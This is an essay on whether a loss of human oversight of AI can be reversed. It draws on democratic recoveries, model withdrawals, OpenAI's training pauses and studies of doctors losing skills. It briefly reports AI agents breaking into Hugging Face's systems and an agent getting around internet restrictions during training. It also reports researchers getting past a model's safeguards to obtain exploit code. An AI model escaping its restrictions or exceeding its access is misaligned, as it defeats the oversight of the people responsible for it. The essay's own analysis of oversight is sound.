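Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, define a "U-turn" as a decline in democracy that soon leads to a recovery. V-Dem, the Gothenburg institute where most of them work, reports that 46 per cent of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown of democracy and then a recovery. In most of these cases the recovery was fairly quick, on average within five years of the start of the decline.

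Stopping the decline before democracy breaks down is rarer. It happened in 11 per cent of declines, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary on a European Union website. About 43 per cent of declines have had neither kind of recovery, though some of the recent ones may still turn around. The odds of recovery have improved. In the past 30 years, democracy returned in 54 per cent of the cases where it had broken down.

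The five-year average partly reflects the definition of a U-turn, which excludes countries that recover only after several decades. It is also unclear how well the recoveries last. V-Dem finds that most countries return to roughly their earlier level of democracy. But in another analysis, of countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90 per cent failed to maintain their regained level for even five years.

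Kaufman (2025) points out that counts of collapsed democracies leave out the many more countries where democracy eroded but did not collapse. Losing oversight of AI would probably look more like these milder cases, since elections would continue.

In V-Dem's recent examples, the Maldives and Zambia, the president was voted out. South Koreans protested in huge numbers until parliament impeached their president and the constitutional court removed her. According to Capacity4dev, would-be autocrats who fail before democracy breaks down have typically made serious mistakes, such as mismanaging the economy. If AI brought abundance, voters might never have that reason to turn on their government.

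### OpenAI removes GPT-4o twice

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some paying users had grown fond of GPT-4o's warm conversational style and protested. OpenAI quickly gave it back to them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

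OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing that it would. OpenAI (2026) said that users had told it they needed more time to move creative work to other models, and that it had since made its newer models friendlier and easier to customise. It also said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates people's attachment to the model, because most people use ChatGPT for free and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be several hundred thousand people.

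Some of them campaigned under the slogan #keep4o, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Business and education customers could keep using the model in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. OpenAI retired two more models later that year, giving 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

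People fought to keep a model even though they could use a newer one in the same app. They wanted to keep its tone of voice and a familiar way of working, which suggests that people don't resist only because of material losses. A family that relied on AI for medical care would have much more to lose.

But the second removal stuck, probably because the company had made the alternatives more appealing and most people had already switched. Anyone trying to remove a dangerous system for the sake of oversight may not have that advantage, because it could be the system everybody prefers and there might be no time to wait for users to switch.

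### Fable 5 disappears for 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a few trusted partners. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

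The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same things, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the finding. The company still trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the researchers' technique over 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

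While the ban was in force, Anthropic argued that a recall was inappropriate for a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", as quoted in *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (Pygas, 2026). If regulators accepted this argument, AI systems would become harder to stop as more people used them, even though any danger would also reach more people.

Users mostly seem to have wanted the model back. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said developers had eagerly awaited its return. Once it was back, some complained about the new filter, the price and a temporary limit on use. One developer told others he was "happy, but mostly disappointed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. A group called BridgeMind claimed that the model's score on BridgeMind's debugging test had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter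 kept passing ordinary tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently confirmed that result.

These complaints are a small example of the fear that tighter control will make a service worse. Some of the developers may have agreed that the model needed safeguards, but they still noticed the drawbacks.

The suspension is weak evidence of what would happen if people lost a service they relied on, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. The suspension does show how quickly a government can stop an AI system when one company controls access to it. But the order also cut off people around the world who had no vote in the United States and no part in the negotiations to lift it.

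### OpenAI pauses its training

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

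In late September, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

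Inference means running an existing model, so this wording could in theory cover products as well as research. But news reports described a pause in training, and none appears to mention the public losing a service. Neither pause seems to have led to protests by users, who could still use ChatGPT.

That fits the idea that people object more to losing a service they use than to waiting for one they have never tried. GPT-4o's fans knew what they were missing, but nobody yet relied on GPT-6.1 Astra for their work. Other explanations are possible. The pauses were short and followed alarming incidents, and most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast. OpenAI had also chosen to pause, whereas the government forced Anthropic to.

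A ten-year pause might meet more resistance, especially from patients hoping for a new treatment. Companies and investors, rather than the public, would probably oppose it most strongly, and they have more influence over governments than users of a discontinued chatbot do.

If people do mind delays less than withdrawals, the easiest time to insist on oversight is before a system becomes popular, but that is also when there is least evidence of what could go wrong. A council that wants a human to hear every contested decision about care hours could write this into its first AI contract without taking anything away from residents. Adding the same rule ten years later might mean higher council tax or longer waits, which residents would notice.

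### Do doctors forget how to manage without AI?

Switching off an AI system helps only if people can still do its work. The best-known evidence that people lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 in roughly the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall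 was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

When the same doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was no better than before they had AI, and the difference could be due to chance. If the fall in unaided detection was real, the centres may have come to need AI just to do about as well as they had done without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested doctors might have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with an average of 27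 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it could not rule out every difference between the patients examined before and after. The number of advanced adenomas, the type that matters most for cancer, barely changed per examination. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and his co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

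A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the figures below can be compared within each row but not between countries.

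| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish "after" results come from days without AI in a period when the doctors still used it on other days, while the Norwegian ones come from after the AI was taken away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. However, some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change among them.

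The research is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study.

The Norwegian result is encouraging for anyone who wants to take back a task from AI, at least while trained people are still doing it. These doctors had all learned to find polyps without AI, and they kept examining patients themselves while using it. But a council that lets AI set everyone's care hours may employ nobody who still does that work.

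Suppose the council has 20 people who assess care needs, and each year a tenth of those remaining leave without being replaced. After five years 12 are left, and after ten years seven. If the AI has made all the decisions in the meantime, even those seven haven't assessed anyone for a decade. The council would have to hire and train new people, and its training material might by then consist mostly of the AI's decisions.

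### Easier to switch off, harder to replace

In some ways an AI system is easier to remove than an elected leader who has weakened the courts. A leader who has broken the law may fear prison if he loses power, and so have a strong reason to rig the next election. A software supplier that loses a contract loses money, and it may lobby or sue to keep the contract, but it doesn't command the police. Officials who approved an unlawful system may have more to fear than the supplier, and Robodebt showed that some will mislead an investigator.

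Competition between suppliers also helps. If one company refuses to explain its system's decisions, a tax office can hire another that will, whereas a country has only one constitutional court. When Fable 5 disappeared, its users could switch to older Claude models or to another company.

But competition makes it easier to replace one AI system than to do without AI. A government that stops one model leaves competing models running, and some of them may be abroad. If Anthropic is right that other models could do what alarmed the government about Fable 5, people could still get that ability elsewhere after Fable 5 was suspended. A company that pauses alone also risks losing customers to competitors that don't, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to pause first.

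Another advantage of democracies is that an election can remove a leader and let his successor start repairing several institutions at once. No single decision would restore human appeals across thousands of contracts, because even if parliament required them by law, each agency would still need to find the staff.

If people's incomes also depended on the system, they might tolerate a loss of oversight that the earlier arithmetic showed they would never have agreed to sell. British respondents disliked the idea of a state that depends on AI, but their dislike wouldn't bring back the experts such a state had lost.

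Whether an AI has to be taken away depends on what people are trying to restore. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, so the government gained more control over it without keeping it off the market. Similarly, a council could go on using AI to set care hours but let officials overturn its mistakes. If the AI made 5,000 decisions a year and people contested 3 per cent of them, the officials would have 150 cases to review, which even a few assessors who still knew the job could handle.

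Being able to stop the system requires much more. People would then have to make all 5,000 decisions, or the council would need a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults. Without such a fallback, the council's right to cancel the contract would be of little use, because cancelling would leave disabled people with no care plan. A supplier who knew this could refuse to make improvements, and the official who reviewed appeals couldn't credibly threaten it with cancellation.

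A loss of human oversight of AI may be easier to reverse than a loss of democratic checks at first, but harder later. In the first year, a council can still call on its old staff and cancel the software like any other contract. Later, it may still have the legal right to take decisions back but be unable to use it.

### Can society wait for the problems to appear?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will deal with these problems as they emerge, partly because they will understand the problems better by then and can use powerful AI to help. The essay contrasts this gradual change with a sudden seizure of power, which people might not recognise until it was too late to resist.

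Its author also sketches how the response could fail. People might convince themselves they were losing nothing and treat warnings as personal attacks. AI companies might stop offering models that described the problem accurately, because those models made the companies look bad and customers preferred flattery. Governments that saw the danger might distrust each other too much to agree on a remedy, partly because none could verify what another country's AI would do. The author finds this story more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely on that scale.

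The cases so far suggest that how quickly an AI can be withdrawn depends on more than noticing the problem. With Fable 5, outside researchers found a weakness, the government learned of it, and one company could cut off access that day. Even if the government overreacted, it was able to respond, and users had other models to turn to in the meantime.

Waiting for problems to emerge worked badly with Robodebt. The scheme ran for almost three years after it came under heavy criticism, even though a court could order a remedy and the victims knew they had received debt notices.

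Lost oversight is harder to notice when services are good. Someone outside the agency would need access to its records, the expertise to find mistakes, and a press or parliament willing to listen. A court or minister would then need the authority to change the system, and the agency would need people who could take over at least some of the system's work. Democracies that reverse a policy can often rely on judges, journalists and opposition politicians who remember how things used to work. After an agency has used AI for fifteen years, the people who remember how it worked before may be gone.

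Governments could deliberately preserve these abilities. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI turned off and measure doctors' performance with and without it. They accept that doctors will practise some skills less when AI does part of the job, and think this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors would need without it. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a cyberattack could take the AI away without notice, which is another reason to practise working without it.

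A council could do something similar by having people assess one in twenty care cases from scratch, without seeing the AI system's answer. With 5,000 cases a year, that would be 250 assessments. These assessments would keep a few people in practice, give new staff a way to learn, and show where human and AI decisions differed. They would also cost money every year, and if the AI seemed to be working well, a council looking for savings might well cut them first.
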